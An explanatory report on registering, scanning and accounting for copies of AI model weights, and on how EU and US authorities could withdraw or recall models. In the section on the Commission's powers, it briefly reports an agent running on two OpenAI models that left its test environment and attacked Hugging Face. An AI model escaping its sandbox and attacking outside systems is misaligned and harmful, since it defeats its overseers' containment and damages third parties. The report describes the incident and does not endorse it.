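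A second registry reduces the risk of an outage but adds copies. Harbor can replicate models automatically from a central registry to others near the machines that use them, and the register needs an entry for each replica. If approval for a new model takes weeks, some engineers will probably download it from elsewhere and bring it in on a disk. A strict approval rule can therefore make the register less complete than a slightly looser rule that people follow.

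Cache and peer logs cover copying after a pull. Nodes should send their log entries to central storage as they write them, since a node can disappear within hours. Storage space is rarely a problem. If each entry takes up 1 KB, the 10,500 events from 500 nodes pulling a 20-layer model take up about 10 MB.

Joining the logs can be harder than storing them. Dragonfly (2026) reports that its clients before version 2.4.0 based a layer's task ID on its download URL instead of its digest. The same layer may therefore have several IDs, and a cluster with both older and newer clients needs a table that links every ID to a digest.

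Operators can also query Dragonfly directly. Its "get_image_distribution" request takes an image's address and returns the image's layers that are in Dragonfly's caches, along with the addresses of the machines that have each one. Running it every hour would give the register a regular list of cached copies. However, the request goes to the Manager, which Dragonfly's default installation does not include.

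Manual imports leave the least evidence. An import script can hash the file and create the register entry, so that staff do not have to remember to fill in a form. One import may also lead to many copies. Dragonfly, for example, has a command that adds a local file to its peer-to-peer network, from which other machines can export it. The command prints an ID number, which belongs in the register with the digest.

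Serving software that hashes the weights at every start can also refuse to load any whose digest is not in the register. This catches manual imports even when staff forget to report them. However, if the register is unavailable, no new instance can start unless its node keeps a recent copy of the register. Someone with control of a node could still bypass the check by running other serving software.

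### Scanning the machines

*Binding Operational Directive 23-01*, from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, is a useful benchmark for how often to scan. It requires federal civilian agencies to search for the devices on their networks every seven days, covering at least all the IPv4 addresses they use, but it excludes short-lived assets such as containers. A weekly search for weights would be a reasonable starting point, but it would often miss copies on short-lived nodes. A node that exists for six hours has about a one in 28 chance of being present during a weekly scan. Such nodes should run the scan themselves when they start and again before they shut down.

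The easiest source of data on a Kubernetes cluster is the list of images in each node's status, because an operator can read it without logging in to the node. By default, the list stops at 50 images. Phalanx's *Kubernetes kubelet nodeStatusMaxImages setting for Nublado*, from the software project behind the Rubin Observatory's data platform, describes a program that used this list when loading large images onto nodes in advance. When the limit kept an image off the list, the program repeatedly tried to load it even though it was already on the node, and left it out of a menu for users.

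Flexera's *Kubernetes image details gathered by the KRM agent not showing* describes a commercial inventory product that missed images because of this limit, until Flexera fixed the product in 2025. A node that reports exactly 50 images probably has more. After saving any records that a restart would change, an operator can remove the limit by setting nodeStatusMaxImages to −1 and restarting the kubelet.

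Even a complete list of images omits weights stored elsewhere. Hugging Face's *Command Line Interface (CLI)* documents "hf cache ls", which lists every model and version in a Hugging Face cache in a form a register can import. The scan has to run it on each user's cache. Another command, "hf cache verify", compares files with the checksums on the hub, including files in ordinary folders, and can treat extra files as an error. But it has to be told which repository to compare against, so it can't identify an unlabelled weight file. To do that, the scan has to hash the file and search for the result in the list of digests.

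Hashing 2 TB of model files on a node takes about 33 minutes at 1 GB per second. The weekly scan can avoid most of this work by hashing only files whose size or modification date has changed. A full scan every month or so would catch files whose dates someone has altered.

### Deletions and retention

When someone deletes a copy, its entry should stay in the register, with the date and evidence of the deletion. If the same digest later turns up on that machine, the old entry shows that the copy has been restored.

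A successful delete command is weak evidence that a copy is gone. When someone removes one version of a model from Hugging Face's cache, the software keeps any file that another version still uses, which may include the weights. In Dragonfly's console, an operator can search for a model by its manifest's address but cannot yet delete it that way. Deletion works on individual tasks and takes some time, and it is complete in Dragonfly only if the result has no list of failures. The register should mark a copy as deleted only after a scan no longer finds its digest.

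Automatic clean-up needs a different trigger because nobody issues a command. Kubernetes' *KEP-4210* describes a counter of images a kubelet has removed. The counter does not identify the images, but a rise on one node is a good reason to scan that node again.

A company should keep its raw logs for at least as long as a version normally stays in use, plus the time it usually takes to discover a problem. The fault in the customer-support model was discovered 134 days after the company pushed the model, when the earliest logs had already expired. Keeping logs for a year would have been enough in that case, though a theft may take longer to discover. Raw logs contain names and addresses, so privacy rules may limit how long the company can keep them. Before they expire, the company can copy the digest, machine and date into the register, whose entries are small enough to keep indefinitely. This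 preserves most of what a tracer needs.

### Logs compared with scans

A register could rely on logs or scans alone, but each would miss different copies:

| Situation | Register built from logs | Register built from scans |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pull | shows the time and usually the source | shows the copy, with only a rough date |
| Disk made from a snapshot | missed, unless it includes the cloud provider's records | found if the disk is attached to a scanned machine |
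| Node that existed for a few hours | found if its logs went to central storage | usually missed |
| Machine that is switched off | still listed from its earlier pull | missed |
| Copy that someone has deleted | still listed, unless there is a record of the deletion | no longer listed |
| Version quantised on the machine | missed | missed by digest, but its size may attract attention |

For a recall, scans are a better starting point than logs because they find the copies that could run today. Logs matter more after a theft, since the organisation can't scan the thief's machine. An organisation that can afford both should use both and record which method found each copy, so that it can compare the two lists and estimate how many copies both methods missed.

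### Estimating what both methods miss

Suppose a company's logs list 150 machines that should have a copy of a model. A scan finds copies on 180 machines, 140 of which are also in the logs. That leaves 10 machines only in the logs and 40 only in the scan, so the two lists together cover 190 machines.

Capture-recapture, a method that biologists use to count animals, estimates how many more there are. The scan is treated as a test of the logs. Of the 180 machines it found, the logs had named 140, or 78%. If the logs also name 78% of all the machines with a copy, then 150 is 78% of the total:

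N = 150 × 180 / 140 ≈ 193

The estimate suggests that both methods missed about three machines. It could be off by about four in either direction by chance, but the total number of machines can't be less than 190 if all the entries are correct.

Before trusting this number, the company should check the ten machines that only the logs name. If six of them have since deleted their copies, the log count falls to 144 and the estimate to 144 × 180 / 140, or about 185. Recording mistakes can also hide matches between lists, a problem Seber, Huakau and Simmons (2000) studied in patient lists in *Capture–Recapture, Epidemiology, and List Mismatches*. If the company fails to match five machines because they have different names in the two lists, the overlap falls to 135 and the original estimate rises to 200.

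#### The independence assumption

The calculation assumes that the two lists are independent, meaning that the scan is just as likely to find a machine whether or not it appears in the logs. This is often untrue. For example, an offline machine can't send logs or respond to a scan. Suppose the company also has 30 machines with the model in an isolated network. None of them appears in either list, so the three counts stay the same and the estimate is still 193, although the true number is about 223.

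Lum and Ball (2015), in *Estimating Undocumented Homicides with Two Lists and List Dependence*, examined the same problem in counts of people killed by police in the United States. A government report had compared two lists and, assuming they were independent, estimated 7,427 deaths over eight years. But deaths that attracted media attention were probably more likely to be on both lists. Lum and Ball measured the dependence between similar lists from five other countries, applied the results to the American lists and estimated about 10,000 deaths. In their experience, most such lists overlap more than independence would predict, so estimates that assume independence are usually too low.

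The company can run a similar check by choosing an odds ratio, θ. This is the odds that the scan finds a machine named in the logs, divided by the odds that it finds one the logs missed. The number of machines missing from both lists is then

θ × (10 × 40) / 140

| Odds ratio | Machines missed by both | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (independent) | 3 | 193 |
| 2.4 | 7 | 197 |
| 10 | 29 | 219 |

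With an odds ratio of about 2.4, the published American counts would give a total of 10,000. The company has no particular reason to expect the same odds ratio for its machines, so it should report a range.

Dividing the machines into groups can reveal dependence that the totals hide. Suppose the company's counts break down like this:

| Type of machine | In the logs | In the scan | In both | Estimated total |
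|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cluster nodes | 140 | 160 | 136 | 165 |
| Workstations | 10 | 20 | 4 | 50 |
| All | 150 | 180 | 140 | 215, by adding the groups |

The combined figures gave 193 because both methods are good at finding cluster nodes and poor at finding workstations. The estimate of 50 workstations is rough because it depends on only four matches, but the company can still use it to decide where to look.

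A third list, such as the cloud provider's disk records, also helps because the company can then estimate how much the lists in each pair depend on each other instead of assuming that they are independent. It still has to choose a statistical model, and Wesson et al. (2022), in *Evaluating tools for capture-recapture model selection*, warn that a wrong choice can produce implausible totals. However many lists the company uses, it will still miss machines that have no chance of appearing on any of them.

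### The planted-copy test

The company can measure the register's miss rate more directly by planting copies. A tester creates a harmless file of random numbers with the same format and size as the real weights, and adds its digest to the register's search list under an ordinary model name. The tester then puts the file on randomly chosen machines and counts how many of them appear in the register as having a copy. The people who run the register should not know which machines have the file.

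If the register finds all 60 planted copies, its miss rate could still be above zero. With a true miss rate of p, the chance of finding all 60 is (1 − p)⁶⁰. This falls to 5% when p is about 4.9%, so the 95% upper bound on the miss rate is about 5%. Reducing that bound to 2% would take 149 planted copies, and reducing it to 1% would take 299, with the register finding every one.

Suppose it finds only 57. The observed miss rate is 3 in 60, or 5%, with a two-sided 95% interval of about 1% to 14% by the exact binomial method. If the register lists 190 machines, the true number could therefore be anywhere from about 192 to 221. The one-sided upper bound is about 12%, and this is the fair comparison with the earlier 5%. The three failures may be more useful than the percentage, because the company can find out what went wrong on each of those machines and fix it.

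The results apply only to the kinds of machine in the sample, so a test of 60 cluster nodes doesn't cover laptops. If the sample has 50 nodes and 10 workstations, and the register lists every file on them, the upper bound on the share of files missed is still about 26% for workstations alone. The tester should also avoid choosing machines from the register or the scanner's inventory, since a machine missing from that list could never be sampled. Purchase records and cloud bills are better sources.

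The test files should arrive by several routes, because copying them all by hand tests the scans but not the logs. Some should arrive through an ordinary pull, some from another node and some from a snapshot, with a separate count for each route. A small test file would be easier to distribute, but the scan might skip it. To test whether the register would find a quantised version, the tester also needs to plant a file whose digest is not on the list. When the test is over, the tester can delete the files and check that the register records the deletions.

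### Signs that a register is failing

When machines' clocks disagree, their logs can put events in an impossible order. In the customer-support case, node A received a layer at 09:14 and supplied it to node C at 10:05. If node A's clock had been an hour slow, its log would have put the transfer to node C at 09:05, before node A had a copy. A difference of exactly one hour usually comes from a time-zone setting, and recording all times in UTC prevents this.

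A register that relies on tags can look up to date when it isn't. Typically, every copy listed as "latest" appears to change version in the same minute, with no large transfers at the time, because someone has moved the tag while the machines still have the old weights. Blank digest fields are another warning sign.

Short-lived machines leave entries that nobody can confirm. If nodes keep appearing in the logs but not in the scan, they may have shut down between scans. Clusters also reuse names and addresses, so one entry may combine the histories of several machines. Such an entry looks like a single node that received the same weights many times. The cloud provider's ID for each machine is a safer identifier than its name.

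With contractors, the problem is often a missing entry. If a contractor's account has downloaded a model but the register lists no copy outside the company, the register is almost certainly incomplete. Ojewale and colleagues recommend logging each handoff between organisations as a separate event, which would at least record a date and a responsible person. The contract can also require the contractor to run the same scan and return the results. The company has to take those results largely on trust, unless it encrypts the weights and logs each release of the decryption key.

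People usually notice backups when a digest that the register marks as deleted reappears, often on a machine that someone has just restored. Many backup programs split and compress files, so searching for the weight file's digest will not find the copy inside the backup. The program's catalogue is a better place to look because it normally lists each file's original path and exact size. The register needs an entry, with an expiry date, for every backup that includes the weights. If a company keeps backups for 12 months and deletes a faulty model from its machines on 12 October, the last backup copy may not expire until the following October.

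## What regulators can require and what a withdrawal order can reach

Governments can require developers to keep records of copies, and they can use those records to check whether an order to withdraw a model has worked. The European Union has written rules on copies and withdrawals. The United States has ordered one developer to cut off access to two models, and some members of Congress now worry about models that no such order could reach.

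### The European Union's Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on developers of the most advanced general-purpose models, including adequate cybersecurity. A voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, sets out how to meet those duties. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, developers that sign can follow the Code to show that they comply with the Act, while others must show it by other means. The Commission, the EU's executive body, lists 21 signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, the one that covers copies of weights. Meta, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI are not on the list.

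Under Appendix 4.2 of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), signatories commit to accounting for every stored copy of a model's unreleased weights by keeping a secure internal list of the devices and locations that hold them. The Code calls this list a "registry", but it is unrelated to registry servers. Other measures in the appendix would help keep the list accurate, such as alerts when someone copies weights to an unmanaged device.

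The weights of a closed model count as "unreleased" even if millions of people use the model over the internet, because the duty lasts until the developer either makes the weights publicly available for download or securely deletes them. The duty appears to cover copies on customers' servers too, since the wording is not limited to the developer's own machines. It probably does not cover weights that a server streams straight into GPU memory, because the Code refers to stored copies. The Code's glossary does not define secure deletion, so a developer that deletes a model from its machines but keeps backups for another year should assume that the duty continues until the last backup expires.

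A model is exempt if it is less capable than at least one open-weight model. This makes sense for preventing theft, because a thief would gain little by stealing a model worse than one available as a free download. It is less suitable for recalls. Suppose a developer finishes a closed model in January and a better open-weight model appears in September. The developer could then stop listing copies of its model, even though thousands of customers might still use it and a serious fault might be found in November. Maintaining the register takes little work compared with rebuilding it.

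Signatories may also replace the list with another measure that achieves the same objective, but they have to justify the substitution in the model report they send to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules. That report describes a developer's security measures, including how it keeps track of its copies. It does not have to include the list, so the Commission has to ask the developer where the copies are.

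### The Commission's powers over models

The European Commission has been able to enforce the Act against developers of general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. *Article 91* lets it request a developer's compliance documents and any further information it needs to assess compliance. If the developer has signed the Code, that could include entries from the register of copies.

*Article 93* of the EU AI Act allows the European Commission to request that a developer restrict a model's supply, withdraw the model or recall it. If the developer fails to comply, *Article 101* allows the Commission to fine it up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The €15 million limit applies to any company with a turnover below €500 million.

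It is less clear what a recall would involve, because the European Commission's *Article 3* defines "recall" and "withdrawal" only for AI systems, the products that people build with models. Withdrawing a system means stopping its further supply. Recalling it means getting it back, taking it out of service or disabling its use by deployers, the organisations that use it professionally. If the same meanings apply to models, a recall would reach existing copies but a withdrawal would not. Neither definition mentions deletion, and a customer that returns a file to the developer still has the weights unless it also deletes its own copy. An order meant to remove the weights should therefore require deletion explicitly.

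These powers apply to the developer, not to everyone who has a copy. A cloud company that hosts someone else's model, or a customer that runs it in its own building, is not the model's provider under the Act. National authorities enforce most of the rules for AI systems, so the Commission may need their help to reach these copies.

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) allows the European Commission to take interim measures, even before it opens formal proceedings, if there is an urgent risk of serious damage and an apparent infringement. These measures can include keeping a model off the market.

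The same regulation lets the Commission demand access to a model's weights and hosting infrastructure, at any level the developer gives its own employees. An inspector could then compare a register with the machines. But the Commission can also require the developer to switch off any logging that would record the inspector's activity. If that logging also covers other people, a copy someone makes during the inspection might leave no record. The developer should note which logs it switched off and for how long, so that a later investigator does not mistake the gap for a period without activity.

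So far the Commission has only requested information. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* (2026) dates the first formal requests to 29 August. Some concerned copyright, and others safety and security, including protection against physical and human threats. They followed a series of incidents over the summer. In one, according to Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026), an agent running on two OpenAI models left its test environment and attacked Hugging Face.

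A Commission spokesperson said in September that the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall models in extreme cases, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026). In October the Commission questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about the incidents. Newsit's *Η Κομισιόν βάζει στο «στόχαστρο» OpenAI και Anthropic για κυβερνοεπιθέσεις*, citing Bloomberg, reports that formal investigations could begin in December or January, but that the Commission had sent the two companies only requests for information. Nobody has yet tested how recalling a model under the Act would work.

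### The June 2026 letter to Anthropic

The nearest thing to a recall of a major model came on 12 June 2026, when US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic about two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. From then on, the company needed a licence to export either model or to give any foreign national access to it. The Commerce Department said it was concerned that military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia could get help from the models (The Straits Times, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, 2026).

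The letter covered foreign nationals inside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the company received the letter at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time and, to comply, had to disable both models for all its customers. It did so that night. Anthropic objected that a narrow way around one model's safeguards did not justify recalling a product that hundreds of millions of people used.

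The shutdown was fast because customers used the models over the internet and had no copies of the weights. Anthropic did not have to find or delete anything. It evidently kept the weights, since Xinhua's *Anthropic says U.S. government lifts export controls on its powerful AI models* (2026) reports that the government lifted the controls on 30 June and that the company planned to begin restoring access the next day.

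The Commerce Department's restriction depended on people's nationality, which registry logs, digests and key releases do not show. Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that Anthropic could not block only foreign nationals at short notice, so Americans lost access as well. Two weeks after the first letter, the department exempted certain trusted partners from the restriction on Mythos 5, and the foreign employees of both those partners and Anthropic. A list of approved organisations is much easier to apply than a rule about every user's nationality.

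The letter may be a weak precedent. It required a licence for any export, re-export or transfer of the models, according to the wording quoted in The Straits Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*. But export-control experts cited in The Straits Times say companies generally provide AI models through remote access, which the export regulations do not control. Mondaq also describes it as new to treat access to a model as an export. The controls were lifted after 18 days, which left open whether such access counts as an export.

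### Chinese models in American companies

An order to a developer is far less useful when the weights are public and the developer is abroad. In November 2026 the chairmen of the House Homeland Security Committee and the Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party published a report on American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026). It found that these models were already widely used across the economy and that much of this use was hard to track.

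The chairmen compare the models to equipment from Huawei and ZTE, two Chinese companies whose products spread through American telephone networks because they were cheap and worked well. They write that removing such technology takes years and costs taxpayers billions of dollars. Smalley (2026), in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, presents this as a warning about what would happen if the models became established.

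The comparison is only partly convincing. Replacing a radio mast means sending someone to the site, while a company that uses an ordinary open-weight model through a standard interface may be able to switch to another in days. Switching takes longer if the company has trained the model further, as Cursor did with Kimi K2.5, because it would have to repeat that work on the new model. Deleting every copy of a model is harder than removing every mast, because a network operator knows roughly how many masts it has and nobody can make another by copying a file. Officials who promise to "remove" a model should therefore say whether they mean replacing it in products or deleting the weights.

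Even a company that openly uses a Chinese model may have no copy of it. Airbnb said its few Chinese models ran only through approved American service providers, according to Outlook India's *US Lawmakers Eye Curbs on Chinese AI as Tech Rivalry Deepens*. A search of Airbnb's own machines might find no weights, so an investigator would have to ask those providers. The House report's recommendations include the heading "Know What Is Running". A rule with that aim would need to cover both the company that uses the model, which should name its host, and the host, which should record the digest.

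### National lists and confinement to a few sites

Some proposals would have developers enter their most powerful models in a government-run national model registry, which would not necessarily record where copies are. Similarly, the report that signatories of the EU's Code send to the AI Office covers a model's design, training, capabilities, versions and expected uses in some detail, but has no required field for where the weights are stored.

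Adding every copy to a national list would be impractical, since a large cluster can create and delete hundreds of copies in a day. A shorter entry could be almost as useful in a withdrawal if it contained the digests of each released version, the organisations that hold copies with the developer's permission, and a contact at each one. Those organisations would keep the detailed registers, and officials could check a sample of the registers by planting test files.

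Another approach is to reduce the number of places that hold the weights. The Code refers developers to RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report that recommends keeping all copies on a limited number of monitored systems with controlled access. A government could go further and require developers to keep a dangerous model's weights at a few sites that inspectors have verified.

Confinement limits the number of sites more than the number of copies, because a single data centre may hold the same model on thousands of nodes. Its main advantage is that the developer can monitor what leaves each site. Suppose a site normally sends out only text, and its network blocks outgoing traffic above 10 GB a day. A thief would need at least 100 days to copy out a 1 TB model, or about 25 days if they first quantised it to a quarter of its size. Someone could still carry a disk out, so the site would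 also need searches and a record of every storage device.

Confinement has commercial drawbacks. Distant users may wait slightly longer for answers, one site's failure can affect more customers, and nobody can run the model in their own building. Confinement also has to begin before the weights spread, because a government cannot confine a model that people have already downloaded.

### One order and three kinds of model

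Suppose a regulator discovers on 1 March that a model gives dangerous instructions after a simple change to the prompt. It orders the developer to end all use of the model within a week and to have every copy deleted within a month. The evidence available depends on how the developer has distributed the weights:

| Part of the order | Closed model on the developer's servers | Closed model on customers' machines | Open-weight model |
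|---|---|---|---|
| Prevent new copies | registry permissions and pull logs | registry logs and delivery records | removal from each hub |
| End use | request logs and tests from outside | key-release log and customers' server logs | each host's request logs |
| Delete stored copies | register and scans | customers' scans, or destruction of the keys | scans by each organisation that has to comply |
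| Copies the records miss | stolen copies and unlisted backups | unencrypted copies and isolated sites | private machines and altered versions |

#### A hosted closed model

On 2 March the developer turns off the model's public interface, and its request log shows the last answer at 16:05. The regulator can also check whether the developer has kept the model in use under a different name, by sending the developer's remaining services the prompts that revealed the fault and comparing the answers with the ones it saved. This would not detect internal use, which the regulator would have to look for in the cluster's own records.

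Deletion takes longer. The register lists 612 copies: 600 on nodes, five in registries and caches, and seven in snapshots. A scan finds two more on test disks. The developer deletes all 614 and scans again, but its backups will not expire until the following March. The regulator could order the developer to destroy them early, or let it keep them sealed until then and log any attempt to restore them.

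The regulator may also want one copy kept. If it has not finished testing the model, deleting every copy would destroy its main evidence. The order should then name the copy the developer must keep and the people who may open it.

The register cannot account for weights stolen before the order, because the thief's copy has no entry. If an old log shows an unexplained download, the developer should report it to the regulator along with the list of deletions.

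#### A closed model on customers' machines

Suppose 40 customers run the model on 300 of their own machines. The developer encrypted the weights, and a key service releases the key to approved software. On 2 March the developer stops releasing keys for this version, so no machine can start it again.

Machines that already have the key can keep running the model until their next restart without adding an entry to the key-release log. The developer can avoid this by designing the approved software to request permission again every 24 hours and stop if it gets no reply. Otherwise, the developer has to ask all 40 customers to shut the model down and send their server logs. If 37 reply, the key-release log shows which of the other three customers' machines last received the key, but not where those machines are.

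The encrypted files matter less because, if the developer destroys every copy of the key, the files left on customers' disks are useless, including those in backups nobody has found. The order should specify whether destroying the key counts as deletion. For a regulator concerned about misuse, it probably should count, provided no decrypted copy remains.

That condition is hard to prove at an isolated site. A customer without an internet connection may run its own key service, so the developer would have no record of the keys released there, and an official might have to visit. If the developer delivered the weights unencrypted, it has to rely on customers' own scans. Its contracts should require these scans before any order arrives, because a customer has little reason to agree to them afterward.

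#### An open-weight model

If the model's weights are public, the developer can delete its repository on 2 March, which stops downloads from that page. It should first save the hub's statistics, since these may disappear with the repository. If its request-level export lists 25,000 users by hash, the developer can't write to any of them because it doesn't have their names. If the model was gated, the developer has the email addresses of the people it approved, but not those of anyone who got the weights from them.

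The regulator then has to approach other organisations, if the law allows it to. The hub can search its other repositories for files with the same digests and remove these exact copies, which would eliminate many of the re-uploads that tend to follow a deletion. It can also find converted or fine-tuned versions that name the original as their parent. Versions that do not name it will stay online until somebody compares their weights with the original's.

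Hosting companies are the most useful organisations to approach. Each can stop serving the model and use its request logs to show when the model last answered a request. The regulator could also publish the digests so that other companies can search their own disks for matching files, although this could help someone find a surviving copy.

The records do not help much beyond this. People who run the model at home for personal reasons are not deployers under the EU's AI Act, and nobody keeps a list of them. Hosts in other countries may ignore the order. Someone with the file on a disconnected disk can bring it back years later. The regulator could truthfully announce that the main hubs no longer offer exact copies and that 12 named hosts stopped serving the model by 8 March, but not that the model was gone.

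The order should also state that it covers altered versions, because if it lists only digests, a host can comply by switching to a quantised version of the same faulty model. But an order covering every model derived from the original may include products such as Cursor's, in which further training might have removed the fault. A workable compromise would be to cover all derived versions by default and exempt any that pass the regulator's test.

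### Objections to keeping and sharing records

Pull logs can reveal when an employee works, from where and on what. A rule that made companies keep them for years would create a large store of personal data. Most of that data need not be kept, because the company can delete names and addresses once it has checked each entry in its register. Records of what people ask a model are far more sensitive, and tracing copies does not require them. Anthropic keeps customers' data for 30 days, but it does so to detect attempts to get around Fable 5's safeguards, and it acknowledges that this harms its relations with customers. Complying with the June letter would have required another intrusive record, the nationality of every user.

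Cost is a stronger objection for small companies than for large developers. The Code's security duties fall on a handful of companies with the most advanced models, which can phase them in as their models become more capable. Extending a similar duty to everyone who uses an open-weight model would affect start-ups with nobody to run weekly scans. According to Outlook India, Daniel Remler of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, told CNBC that the US government may also worry about harming start-ups that rely on Chinese models. Limiting the duty to government suppliers and large hosts would avoid much of this cost and still cover many of the machines that matter in a withdrawal.

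Developers can also object that a register would help a thief choose a target, because it shows which data centres hold the weights and which customers have copies. This is a good reason to keep the full register inside the company, as the Code does, and to give officials only the entries they need. The European Commission's regulation protects business secrets in documents that the Commission obtains for formal proceedings. But if a cloud company's records become part of a case against a developer, the developer's outside lawyers and technical experts can normally read them without redactions. The lawyers and experts are not allowed to show the records to the developer, and the Commission can withhold a document if the likely harm outweighs its importance to the defence.

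In the United States, free speech is mainly an obstacle to banning open-weight models. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution pointed out that an outright ban on models freely available online could conflict with the First Amendment. Chan and Remler both suggested instead using procurement rules to discourage government contractors from using Chinese models. Such rules would leave the weights online for anyone else to use. They would also give contractors a reason to find out which models they run, and auditors could check the contractors' answers against the digests on their machines and their hosts' records.
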